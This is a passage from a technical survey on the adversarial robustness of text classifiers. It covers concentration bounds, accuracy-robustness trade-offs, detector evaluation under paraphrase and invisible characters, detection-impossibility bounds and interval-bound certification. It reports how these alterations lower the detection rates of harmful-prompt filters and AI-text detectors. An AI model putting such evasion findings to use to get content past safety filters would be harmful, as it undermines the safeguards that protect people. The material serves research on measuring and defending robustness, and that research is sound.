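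Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, allowed for data that are spread unevenly. They treat an image as n pixel values between 0 and 1, and write U for the highest density that a class of images reaches anywhere, compared with images of uniform random noise. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible images. With a probability of at least

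1 − 2U · e^(−k²/n)

a random image from that class is either misclassified already or within k changed pixels of a different label. If the class is spread evenly (U = 1) and n = 200, changing 33 pixels is enough for 99% of its images.

### How far text meets the premises

Words in a text depend on one another, which can weaken the bound or remove it. Suppose a 200-word text consists of 20 independent ten-word sentences, but the words within each sentence may depend on each other in any way. Changing one sentence may then mean replacing all ten words, so the limit that McDiarmid's inequality places on the mean distance rises from 21.5 words to 68. If the whole text is a single dependent block, the inequality gives no useful limit.

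Rare errors can also be almost as far from most inputs as possible. Suppose 99% of the messages a filter receives are in English and 1% are in Finnish, and the filter mislabels only the Finnish ones. Its error rate is 1%, but almost every word of an English message would have to change to produce an error. The error set is no smaller than in the coin-toss example, but the source almost never produces messages that mix the two languages.

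The bound of Shafahi and colleagues similarly weakens as the density U grows. If each pixel in a class stays within half of its range, U is 2^200 for 200 pixels, and k rises from 33 to 170. For a 200-word text in which only 1,000 of 50,000 vocabulary words are plausible at each position, the formula allows nearly 400 changes, more than the number of words, so the bound rules nothing out. Shafahi and colleagues also show that extra dimensions alone don't make data more vulnerable. They enlarged pictures of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best attainable robustness, relative to the size of the picture, stays the same.

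Nobody has shown that a text classifier's errors have to lie close to most texts, and the evidence from images is mixed. For a standard collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images, and the mean distance from an image to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the mean distance was 1.3. Errors could therefore lie about five times as far away at a similar error rate, so something other than the geometry of the digits must cause the network's vulnerability.

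Even where the bound holds, it permits replacing 21 words in 200 with arbitrary others, which is far more than most perturbation sets allow. The median guarantee for news articles in *CERT-ED* covered eight edits, while the limit on the mean distance for independent tokens at that length and an error of 1% is about 30. Concentration of measure therefore doesn't prevent a classifier that makes some errors from withstanding eight edits to most texts.

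Those replacements may also change the correct label. In this argument, a changed text counts as an error only if the classifier's label is wrong for the new wording. Diochnos and colleagues point out that other researchers compare the classifier's new label with its old one or, as in the formula for worst-case error, with the correct label of the original text. If the replacements change the correct label, both comparisons can count a right answer as an error.

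For a harmful-prompt filter, the error nearest to a harmful prompt could be a harmless text that the filter wrongly flags, which is no use to an adversary. We can restrict E to harmful texts that the filter misses. If 1% of texts are harmful and the filter misses 1% of those, μ is 0.01% and the limit on the mean distance is 30 replacements in 200. But the nearest such text might ask for something quite different from what the adversary wanted.

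Dai and Gifford (2021) point out in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* that the same kind of bound applies to people. They consider all possible images of a given size, most of which look like random static. If a class contains at most half of these images, changing a small number of pixels can move nearly any image in the class out of it. For greyscale images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, changing about 1,630 pixels is enough for more than 99% of the images in the class. The theorem holds for any way of sorting images, including the judgement of a person who labels the meaningful ones and leaves the static unlabelled. These changes can be visible and alter what a picture shows, so proving that a small change alters a label does not prove that a classifier has made a mistake.

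Text does meet the independence premise in one setting, where each replaceable word in a single text is chosen at random from its own fixed list of synonyms. These choices are independent, even if the original words depended on each other. If the text has 50 replaceable words and the classifier mislabels 1% of the resulting versions, the average version is at most 10.7 swaps from a mislabelled one. The correct label is the same for every version, provided that the lists contain only true synonyms. This bound matters when the adversary may swap only a limited number of words, as in *SAFER*. It gives no firm limit for the original text, which may be further from an error than the average version is.

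### When accuracy costs robustness

Concentration of measure suggests that fewer errors should mean greater robustness, if only slightly. Other theorems describe data on which the most accurate classifier is not the most robust. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known example from Tsipras and colleagues (2018). Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability q and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

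Suppose q is 95%, η is 0.1, and there are 900 weak features. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate. One that uses only the average of the weak features is 99.87% accurate, because averaging cancels most of their noise. Suppose an adversary can then shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.2. This can't turn the strong feature from +1 into −1 or the reverse, so the first classifier is still 95% accurate. But it can move the mean of each weak feature from +0.1 to −0.1 or the reverse, which reduces the second classifier's accuracy to 0.13%.

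No classifier can combine the advantages of both. After the shift, most positive inputs look exactly like negative inputs whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Such negative inputs are rare, at 5% of all negatives. To label a share s of the shifted positives correctly, the classifier has to mislabel the same share s of these rare negatives, which adds 0.05s to its error on negatives. The argument is the same with the classes reversed. A classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 1 − δ therefore has a robust accuracy of at most

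δ · q/(1 − q)

With q = 95%, this bound is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 99.9% accurate has at most 1.9%. The words in a sentiment classifier's word lists might correspond to the weak features, since each is weak evidence of sentiment but together they are strong evidence. However, the adversary can shift all 900 features at once, which is like altering the whole text slightly rather than editing a few words.

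Dobriban and colleagues found that unequal class proportions are a different source of conflict between accuracy and robustness. Their data come from two normal distributions with the same spread, centred on +m and −m, and the adversary may move any input by a distance ε that is smaller than the length of m. When the classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier also has the lowest worst-case error. When one class is more common, no classifier can have both the highest accuracy and the lowest worst-case error, however much data or computing power its developers have.

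In their example the positive class makes up 20% of inputs, the centres are at +1 and −1, and ε is 0.5. The best classifier is a threshold in either case, but the two thresholds differ. Their formulas give these figures:

| | Threshold for the lowest ordinary error (0.69) | Threshold for the lowest worst-case error (1.39) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 11.2% | 13.7% |
| Worst-case error | 20.8% | 18.6% |
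| Positive inputs detected, unaltered | 62% | 35% |
| Positive inputs detected, after the worst shift | 42% | 19% |

The adversary can push inputs of both classes across the boundary. Most inputs are negative, so moving the threshold away from them prevents more errors than it causes. The trade-off grows with imbalance in the sense that the distance between the two thresholds is zero for equal classes, 0.69 at 20% positives and 1.10 at 10%. The loss of accuracy does not always grow with imbalance, and by the same formulas it is 2.5 percentage points at 20% positives but 1.9 at 10%.

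Harmful texts are usually the rare class, so this result could matter for filters. However, the threshold with the lower worst-case error would be a poor choice. In the table, it catches fewer than half as many altered positives as the other. The calculation assumes that someone also alters harmless inputs to get them flagged, which few writers of harmless texts would want.

### Separated classes

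In response to such results, Yang and colleagues (2020) argued that accuracy and robustness are compatible when the classes are far enough apart. Suppose that, among the texts the source can produce, any two with different correct labels differ by more than 2r changes. A classifier that gives every possible input the label of the nearest of these texts makes no errors on unaltered texts. If someone alters a text by up to r changes, the original is at most r changes away, while every text of another class is more than r away. The nearest text therefore has the right label, and the classifier's robust accuracy is 100%.

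This does not contradict the trade-off theorems, because the classes in those models overlap. Dobriban and colleagues note that cutting off the overlapping parts of their normal distributions would lead to a large test error. Independent tokens also rule out widely separated classes. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any set, so E can be one of the classes instead of the set of errors. With 200 independent tokens and two equally common classes, the mean distance to either class is at most 8.3 changes. Half of the texts belong to that class and have a distance of 0, so the other half are at most 16.7 changes away on average, and the classes cannot be 17 changes apart.

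Separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but training may not find it. The two spheres of Gilmer and colleagues are 0.3 apart, and a boundary halfway between them would be perfect. Their first network did not learn such a boundary from 50 million points. A simpler network, whose design suited the problem, learned to separate the spheres perfectly from 50 million points but not from one million. When they started that network from a perfect solution, ordinary training introduced errors within 1,000 steps because it reduced the average loss, not the worst-case loss. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that links points within a fixed distance of each other and gives a near-perfect, robust classifier for the spheres.

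*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) measures separation for discrete data as the smallest number of attributes that differ between likely members of two classes. When any word in a text can be replaced freely, this number is often 1, because one word can reverse a review, and Yang and colleagues' argument then guarantees nothing. Allowing only swaps from synonym lists can avoid this problem. If no text can be reached by swaps from originals with different labels, a classifier can label every altered text correctly by giving it the label of its original. But if the lists allow "cheap" to replace both "inexpensive" and "shoddy", then "an inexpensive phone" and "a shoddy phone" can both become "a cheap phone", and any label a sentiment classifier gives that phrase will be wrong for one of the two reviews.

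## Detection rates and false alarms under attack

Developers usually choose a filter's threshold using unaltered texts and then keep it. A tester should therefore measure both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate on altered texts at that same threshold. The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it can stay high or even rise while the filter gets worse at the threshold in use.

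### One filter at one threshold

Suppose a filter's scores for harmless texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and its scores for harmful texts follow N(3, 1). The developers accept false alarms on 1% of harmless texts, which puts the threshold at 2.326. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the detection rate is

P[score > 2.326] = Φ(3 − 2.326) = Φ(0.674) = 75%

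The difference between the scores of a random harmful text and a random harmless one has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(3/√2), or 98.3%.

Now an adversary alters the harmful texts so that each scores one unit lower.

| | Unaltered harmful texts | Altered harmful texts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 75% | 37% |
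| AUC | 98.3% | 92.1% |

The filter loses half of its detections, but the AUC falls by only six points. The AUC measures how often the altered texts score higher than harmless ones, and they still usually do. The filter catches only those that score higher than 99% of harmless texts. Lowering the threshold to 1.326 would bring detection back to 75%, but it would also raise false alarms from 1% to 9.2%. A tester who picks a new threshold for the altered texts and reports only the detection rate would hide this increase.

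The AUC can also rise while detection falls. Suppose the harmful scores have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. At the same threshold, the filter detects 63% of harmful texts, and its AUC is 91.0%. The harmful texts are then altered so that their scores have a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The AUC rises to 98.0%, because few harmful texts now score as low as a typical harmless one. But the detection rate falls to 48%, because many texts that used to score well above the threshold now score just below it.

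### Altering human text as well as machine text

Most tests of AI-text detectors have altered only the machine-written texts and compared them with untouched human ones. But people also alter human writing when they correct its grammar, reformat it or ask a chatbot to polish it. Shill and Nandi (2026) altered both kinds of text in *Attacking Only Half the Data*.

Shill and Nandi took 1,440 human and 720 machine-written documents from RAID, a public collection, covering eight kinds of writing and 11 language models. They altered each document in eleven ways, ranging from misspellings to automated paraphrasing, and scored the originals and altered versions with nine detectors. Seven measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since machine-written text tends to use words to which language models assign high probability. The other two, RADAR and a RoBERTa classifier, are neural networks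 trained to recognise machine text. For each detector, Shill and Nandi set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores for half of the unaltered human documents. On the other half, the nine detectors together had a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, close to the intended 1%.

The table gives the results for paraphrase, in percent. The second AUC column compares paraphrased machine text with unaltered human text, as most earlier tests did, and the third compares paraphrased machine text with paraphrased human text. Fast-DetectGPT appears three times because it was run with three language models.

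| Detector | AUC, no text altered | AUC, machine text altered | AUC, both altered | Detection, unaltered | Detection, altered | False alarms on altered human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 85 | 93 | 81 | 74 | 68 | 14 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 83 | 91 | 73 | 69 | 59 | 20 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 76 | 91 | 74 | 58 | 53 | 15 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 72 | 85 | 66 | 38 | 26 | 7 |
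| Lastde | 84 | 81 | 73 | 41 | 18 | 1 |
| Log-likelihood | 75 | 69 | 67 | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| Log-rank | 77 | 71 | 68 | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| RADAR | 87 | 86 | 79 | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 72 | 81 | 65 | 23 | 19 | 7 |

Paraphrasing the machine texts raised the AUC of five of the nine detectors when measured against unaltered human text, but all nine caught fewer machine texts at the fixed threshold. Both changes were statistically significant for Binoculars. Shill and Nandi explain that the paraphrasing program leaves its own signature on a text and makes the scores of machine texts more uniform, as in the example with the narrower spread. The program leaves the same signature on human text, so some detectors flagged 14% to 20% of the paraphrased human documents as machine-written.

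Invisible characters, which take up no space on the page, caused far more false alarms. The log-likelihood detector, which averages the log probabilities that a language model gives to each token, flagged 98% of the human documents containing them (95% confidence interval: 87% to 100%). Log-rank flagged 81% and Binoculars 62%. Adding the characters only to machine text raised the log-likelihood detector's AUC from 75.2% to 99.6%, so a test limited to that case would have made them seem to improve detection. When both kinds of text contained them, the AUC was 57.6%, not much better than guessing. The detector flagged 95% of the altered machine documents, slightly less than its rate for altered human documents, so a flag was not evidence that a machine had written the text.

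This would happen to the filter with normal scores if an alteration added two units to the score of any text, harmful or harmless, and the tester altered only the harmful texts. The AUC would rise from 98.3% to 99.98% and the detection rate from 75% to 99.6%, because only the harmful texts would gain the two units. The AUC for telling altered harmful texts from altered harmless ones would still be 98.3%, and the filter would now flag 37% of the altered harmless texts. The log-likelihood detector did worse because the invisible characters also brought the scores of human and machine texts closer together. According to Shill and Nandi, the characters moved human scores towards the machine end by 2.3 times the original gap between the two averages, and machine scores by only 1.4 times.

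Nine detectors and eleven alterations make 99 combinations. When only the machine text was altered, the AUC rose in 22 combinations, significantly in 18. When both machine and human text were altered, the AUC rose significantly in none and fell significantly in 39, including 16 of the 18 apparent gains.

Shill and Nandi repeated the test on a second collection, DetectRL, with seven alterations, and again found no significant rise when they altered both sides. The log-likelihood and log-rank detectors flagged all 1,440 human documents that contained invisible characters. Translating documents into another language and back seemed to help RADAR, raising its AUC from 92.1% to 95.6%. But when they translated both sides, RADAR's AUC was 55.4% and it flagged 37% of the human documents. Polishing raised the false-alarm rates of the nine detectors from about 1% to between 5% and 14%. These rates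 are much lower than 98%, but they may matter more in practice because many people have their writing polished.

Evaluating detectors only on unaltered text can favour one that raises far more false alarms on altered human text. When Shill and Nandi ran Fast-DetectGPT with a pair of larger language models, its AUC on unaltered RAID documents rose from 82.8% to 85.4%. But the larger version flagged 99.9% of the human documents with invisible characters, while the smaller one flagged 2%.

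The 98% figure applies only to documents that contain invisible characters, and a detector's developers can prevent the problem by removing the characters before scoring. At the same threshold, this cleaning reduced the log-likelihood detector's false-alarm rate on those documents from 98.5% to 1.0%. Results for such alterations are therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports whether the texts were cleaned first. Cleaning cannot undo changes in wording, such as synonym substitution, which changed about a fifth of the words and reduced Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%, while its false-alarm rate on altered human text stayed close to zero.

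A fixed threshold can also fail without an adversary, when the texts are shorter than those used to set it. When machine texts were cut to 50 words, RADAR's detection rate rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of human texts of that length. Binoculars' performance also varied with the source of the machine text. Its AUC was 100.0% for one configuration of ChatGPT and 43.0% for one configuration of an older model, MPT. That gap is three times the largest loss Binoculars suffered from any alteration.

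Both collections are in English and date from 2024, so detectors may perform differently on the output of newer language models. The alterations were the same for every detector, and nobody searched for the version of each text that a detector handled worst. Against an adversary free to choose among all such changes, the detection rate would therefore be at most the measured rate, and the worst-case false-alarm rate would be at least the measured rate.

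### What rewritten human text counts as

Shill and Nandi count a human document as human even after a program has paraphrased it. Other researchers count it as machine text. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, had four language models rewrite 1,800 human texts, and treated the results as texts that a detector should catch. They also had the models write texts directly and then rewrite those. They tested five detectors, with thresholds set for 1% false alarms on the original human texts, and these are the detection rates of the best two:

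| | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by a model | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| The same text after the model rewrote it | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Human text after a model rewrote it | 30.8% | 15.1% |

Perrone and Romano conclude that a high detection rate for text written directly by a model does not carry over to human text that a model has revised. This holds if the detector is meant to find any use of a language model. But if a school allows students to have a model polish their own essays, 30.8% and 15.1% are false-alarm rates, about 31 and 15 times the intended 1%. Binoculars flagged nearly the same share of paraphrased human text in both studies, 14% in the first and 15.1% in the second, which is too high by the first study's standard and too low by the second's. Evaluators can interpret a detection rate only after deciding which altered texts the detector should flag.

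### How different human and machine text must be

Better detectors can improve these rates only up to a limit, which depends on how much human and machine text overlap. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, express this limit using total variation distance (TV). TV is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a machine's text belongs to the set and the probability that a human's text does. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

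At a given threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. Its detection rate is the probability that a machine's text belongs to this set, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that a human's text does. By the definition of TV,

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV

On the ROC plot, the curve therefore cannot rise above a line that starts at height TV on the left edge and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches the top. The area above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting it from the whole square gives the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues:

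AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

When the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68, whatever its method and however much data its developers have. Catching 90% of machine texts with a false alarm rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

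The bound is proven, but nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) for real text. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it shrinks as language models improve. They calculated the TV exactly for an artificial language with three-token texts, and found that larger networks came closer to the true distribution. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with the web text it imitates. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only sequences of groups. The distance again fell as the models grew.

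Neither experiment covers chatbots, whose developers train them to answer helpfully rather than to reproduce web text. The bound also means that a high AUC implies a high TV. If Binoculars' AUC of 100.0% for one ChatGPT configuration held beyond the sample, the TV between that configuration's text and human text would be at least 0.97. Its AUC of 43.0% on MPT doesn't show that the TV is low, because a different detector might do better. Larger models may have been harder to detect within the GPT-2 family, but the most detectable models in RAID included GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and the least detectable were older models whose text was generated by random sampling.

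Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but object that a detector often has more than one text to judge. A social-media account, for instance, may have hundreds of posts, all written by a person or all by a program. Suppose the TV for a single post is δ. Then there is a set A that contains a human's post with probability p and a machine's post with probability p + δ. The detector counts how many of the n posts belong to A and flags the account if the share exceeds p + δ/2, halfway between the two. If the posts are independent, a standard inequality for sums limits both kinds of error:

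false-alarm rate ≤ e^(−nδ²/2) and miss rate ≤ e^(−nδ²/2)

For δ = 0.2, both rates are at most 1% once there are 231 posts. For δ = 0.1, this takes 922 posts, because the number needed grows with 1/δ². As long as δ is above zero, enough independent posts make detection as reliable as needed. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presents the two papers as an impossibility result and a possibility result. The results are consistent because the TV between two collections of posts grows towards 1 as the collections get larger, and the bound for the collections rises with it.

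The argument assumes that the detector's developers know A and p, which nobody does for real language. It also assumes that the posts are independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extend it to sentences that depend on one another within a topic. The required number increases with the strength of that dependence and the number of sentences per topic. A teacher with a single essay has perhaps 30 sentences on one topic, so the result is of little help. An adversary can also make δ smaller by altering every post.

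Their experiments support the general trend. Several detectors improved with longer texts, in some cases from an AUC of around 50% to around 90%. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but detectors still improved with length. Two of the other results are less convincing. A simple classifier's AUC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged a pair of texts from the same source instead of a single text. If its scores followed normal curves like those in the first example, a second independent text would have raised the AUC only to about 81%, so part of the gain may come from how the researchers built the pairs. They also estimated that the best possible AUC rises from 58% for single words to 97% for six-word sequences. With only 500 passages of each kind, most six-word sequences occur just once, so two samples from the same author would also seem very different.

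Chakraborty and colleagues also claim that the best detector always reaches the AUC bound, but the first example in this section is a counterexample. The TV between N(0, 1) and N(3, 1) is 0.866, so the bound allows an AUC of 99.1% and a detection rate of 87.6% at 1% false alarms. The best detector based on those scores has an AUC of 98.3% and a detection rate of 75%. Its detection rate reaches the bound at only one threshold, 1.5, where the false-alarm rate is 6.7%. At the low false-alarm rates that most users want, the TV bound can therefore be considerably higher than the best achievable detection rate.

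### Detectors of altered inputs

Developers could also leave a classifier unchanged and add a second program that rejects any text that seems altered. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered inputs is closely linked to labelling them correctly, though many researchers have considered detection easier.

In his theorem, a detector is a classifier that may answer "rejected" instead of giving a label. It is robust at distance e on a text x if it labels x itself correctly and, for every version within distance e, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From any such detector we can build an ordinary classifier, without a reject option, that is robust at distance e/2. Given an input z, this classifier works as follows:

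1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects z, search all inputs within e/2 of z for one that the detector does not reject, and use the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, pick a label at random.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance e, meaning that it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other input within e of x. Suppose also that an adversary has changed x into z, at most e/2 away. If the detector labels z, the label is correct. If it rejects z, the search will find an input within e/2 of z that the detector does not reject, because x is one. Whatever input the search finds is at most e from x, so its label is also correct. The new classifier's worst-case error at e/2 is therefore no higher than the detector's at e.

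Edit distance satisfies the theorem's conditions, so a detector that is robust to four word edits yields a classifier that is robust to two. But that classifier may have to search all the texts within two edits of its input, and a nine-word sentence has about 4 × 10^11 of them. Checking them all at 10,000 texts a second would take about 15 months. Tramèr presents the construction as a way to check claims, not as a practical classifier.

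It is useful for that purpose because it needs no new training data. According to Tramèr, the evidence suggests that robust image classifiers are scarce more because of limited data than limited computing power. If so, a claim to detect all alterations up to a distance e is about as surprising as a claim to classify correctly up to e/2. He applied this test to 14 published detectors for images, and for 12 of them the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One detector's reported figures implied 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9, which corresponds to a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%.

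Researchers had tested most of these detectors only on a fixed set of alterations not adapted to the detector, and later researchers defeated several of them with stronger searches. Where researchers had proofs, the results closely matched the theorem. A certified classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255 of the pixel range, and a certified detector had 37% for changes up to twice as large.

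Any limit on the robust accuracy of classifiers therefore also applies to detectors at twice the distance. In Tsipras and colleagues' example with one strong feature and 900 weak ones, a classifier that is 99% accurate has a robust accuracy of at most 19% when the adversary may shift every feature by 0.2. A detector that labels 99% of unaltered inputs correctly thus has a robust accuracy of at most 19% when the adversary may shift every feature by up to 0.4.

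The theorem doesn't rule out all easy detection. A program can find invisible characters in any text because it only has to recognise one kind of change. Limits that come from computing time may not carry over to detection, since the classifier in the proof is very slow. The proof also requires a measure of distance between texts that is the same in both directions and never makes the direct route longer than a detour. Appended text fails the first condition if the adversary can add words but not remove them, and paraphrase has no agreed measure of distance.

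Under Tramèr's definition, rejecting any altered input counts as a success. A detector could therefore reject every polished essay or reformatted message and still count as fully robust, if it labelled the originals correctly. In a system that blocks whatever the detector rejects, the writers of those texts would see each rejection as a false alarm.

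## Guarantees from bounding the network's output

A search for damaging alterations gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a lower bound requires a proof about every text in the perturbation set. Some methods prove this by enclosing the vectors of all the allowed texts in a simple shape, such as a box, and using the network's arithmetic to calculate lower and upper bounds on the score of any point inside it. If a filter flags texts scoring above 0.5, and the calculation puts every allowed version of a harmful text between 0.6 and 0.9, no allowed change can get that text past the filter.

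### Soundness and completeness

The box usually contains points that correspond to no text, and the calculated range of scores is usually wider than the true one. This over-approximation cannot produce a false guarantee, because if every point in the box gets the right label, so does every allowed text.

A verification method is sound if it certifies only texts whose labels no allowed change can alter, and complete if it certifies all such texts. Checking every version is both sound and complete, but takes too long for most texts. Over-approximation is sound but incomplete. If the calculated range for the harmful text ran from 0.4 to 0.9, the filter might miss some version of it, or the calculated range might just be too wide. Ataei (2026) points out in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that users therefore can't tell whether the certificate is weak or the model is fragile.

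Some complete methods avoid listing every version, but solving the problem exactly is still computationally hard. Huang and colleagues' 2019 study of typing errors described complete methods as computationally demanding and difficult to scale. Incomplete methods can be fast enough to run thousands of times during training.

### Interval bounds for a two-word text

The simplest incomplete method, interval bound propagation, finds a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the network. Take a small classifier that reads two-word film comments. It has a vector of two numbers for each word and adds the two vectors to get x₁ and x₂. Then it computes

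h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 6)

score = h₁ + 2h₂ + 0.5

and labels the comment "positive" if the score is above 0. The function max(0, z), known as ReLU, is a standard part of neural networks. The comment is "great film", and the adversary may replace "great" with "good" and "film" with "movie". The vectors are (4, 1) for "great", (3, 2) for "good", (1, 1) for "film" and (0, 2) for "movie".

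1. Draw the boxes. The first word's entries lie in [3, 4] and [1, 2], and the second word's in [0, 1] and [1, 2]. Adding them puts x₁ in [3, 5] and x₂ in [2, 4].
2. Bound the linear parts. For a sum a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ + b in which each xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, the highest value combines positive weights with upper ends and negative weights with lower ends:

   highest value = Σ(aⱼ > 0) aⱼuⱼ + Σ(aⱼ < 0) aⱼlⱼ + b

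The formula for the lowest value swaps l and u, so x₁ − x₂ lies in [3 − 4, 5 − 2] = [−1, 3], and x₁ + x₂ − 6 lies in [3 + 2 − 6, 5 + 4 − 6] = [−1, 3]. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of each interval puts h₁ and h₂ in [0, 3]. Applying the linear formula again gives a score in [0.5, 9.5].

The lowest possible score is above 0, so the network labels all four versions of the comment "positive". Computing the bounds takes about as much work as running the network twice, once for the lower ends and once for the upper ends. A 200-word text with 5^200 versions would also need only about two runs.

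The four versions score 5.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 2.5, so the calculated range is far too wide. Its lower end is too low because the box contains the point (3, 3), which scores 0.5, even though no version of the comment has that vector.

At the upper end, the intervals also do not record how quantities depend on each other. If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is always 0, but the rule for linear sums gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1] because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. In the example, a score of 9.5 would require x₂ to be 2 in the formula for h₁ and 4 in the formula for h₂ at the same time, and no point in the box scores above 7.5.

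If the last constant is −1 instead of 0.5, the calculated range becomes [−1, 8]. The method can then no longer certify the comment, even though all four versions are still "positive", with scores of 4, 2, 2 and 1. In a deep network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further.

### Training on the worst-case bound

Developers can train a network so that its interval bounds stay narrow. Two groups introduced this approach to text classification at the same conference in November 2019. Jia and colleagues trained their networks to minimise

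(1 − κ) · (loss on the original text) + κ · (upper bound on the loss over its perturbation set)

The loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and κ sets how much the worst case counts. The upper bound comes from the same interval calculation as a certificate, so each training step adjusts the weights to make the network more accurate and easier to certify. The boxes start shrunk almost to the original words and grow to full size during training. Using full-size boxes from the beginning lowered certified accuracy by five percentage points.

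Jia and colleagues also let the network learn its own transformation of the word vectors before drawing the boxes, so that the boxes would fit more tightly around lists of synonyms. Without that step, certified accuracy on film reviews never exceeded 52.2%. Giving all synonyms the same vector would be simpler, but chains of near-synonyms would then make words with different meanings share a vector. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, such chains put 19,122 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

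The two tasks were labelling IMDB film reviews and labelling sentence pairs from SNLI. For each SNLI pair, the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The adversary could replace every word in a review, or in the second sentence of a pair, with any synonym listed for that word. The table gives percentages for a convolutional network, which slides a small window along the text, tested on 1,000 reviews, and for a network that ignores word order, tested on 9,824 sentence pairs.

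| Training | IMDB, accuracy under a search | IMDB, certified accuracy | SNLI, accuracy under a search | SNLI, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| With random substitutions added | 35.2 | 0.3 | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| On the worst-case bound | 75.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

For the network in the last row, robust accuracy on the reviews lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. For the SNLI network trained with random substitutions, it could be anywhere from 7.7% to 68.5%, because interval bounds give little information about a network that was not trained to keep them narrow.

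Training for the guarantee reduced accuracy on unaltered texts from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The certifiably trained convolutional network reached only 86% on its own training reviews, less than the ordinary network scored on new ones, and making it larger did not help. Training took two to four times as long per pass through the data. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took only five seconds, however, while the search for misclassified versions took more than three hours.

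Huang and colleagues considered an adversary who may change only a few symbols, such as three words or three letters. A box around each word would allow every word to change at once, which is far more than this adversary can do. They used a different shape instead. Let x be the vector of the whole text and d₁, d₂ and d₃ the changes to it from three separate substitutions. Then

x + d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = ⅓ [(x + 3d₁) + (x + 3d₂) + (x + 3d₃)]

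The text with all three substitutions is therefore an average of three points, each with one substitution exaggerated threefold. A shape whose corners are x and every such point contains all texts with up to three substitutions, and it has only one corner per possible substitution, plus x. The method runs each corner through the first layer, takes the lowest and highest results, and uses ordinary intervals for the later layers.

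The first percentage in each cell is accuracy on unaltered test texts, and the second is robust accuracy. The robust accuracy is exact because the perturbation sets were small enough to check exhaustively.

| Texts and allowed changes | Ordinary training | With random changes added | On the worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, up to 3 typing errors | 79.8 / 10.3 | 79.8 / 13.7 | 74.2 / 73.1 |
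| Film-review sentences, up to 3 synonyms | 84.8 / 69.8 | 85.4 / 71.6 | 81.7 / 76.5 |
| News items, up to 2 typing errors | 89.5 / 65.1 | 88.4 / 72.0 | 87.6 / 87.1 |

Training on the bound lowered accuracy on unaltered test texts by two to six points. It improved worst-case robustness most where ordinary networks were weakest, and much less for synonyms, where the perturbation sets were smaller.

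All these networks were shallow. Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to loosen as layers were added. Jia and colleagues saw signs of this in their LSTM, where the intervals pass through one step for each word. Even after training on the bound, the LSTM's certified accuracy on IMDB was 63.0%, compared with 74.2% for the convolutional network.

### Why attention is hard to bound

BERT and today's language models are transformers, which combine information from different words through attention. For each word, an attention layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To see how much one word should draw on another, it multiplies the matching entries of the first word's query and the second word's key, adds the products and divides by a constant. The softmax function then turns the resulting scores s₁, …, s_K into positive weights that add up to 1:

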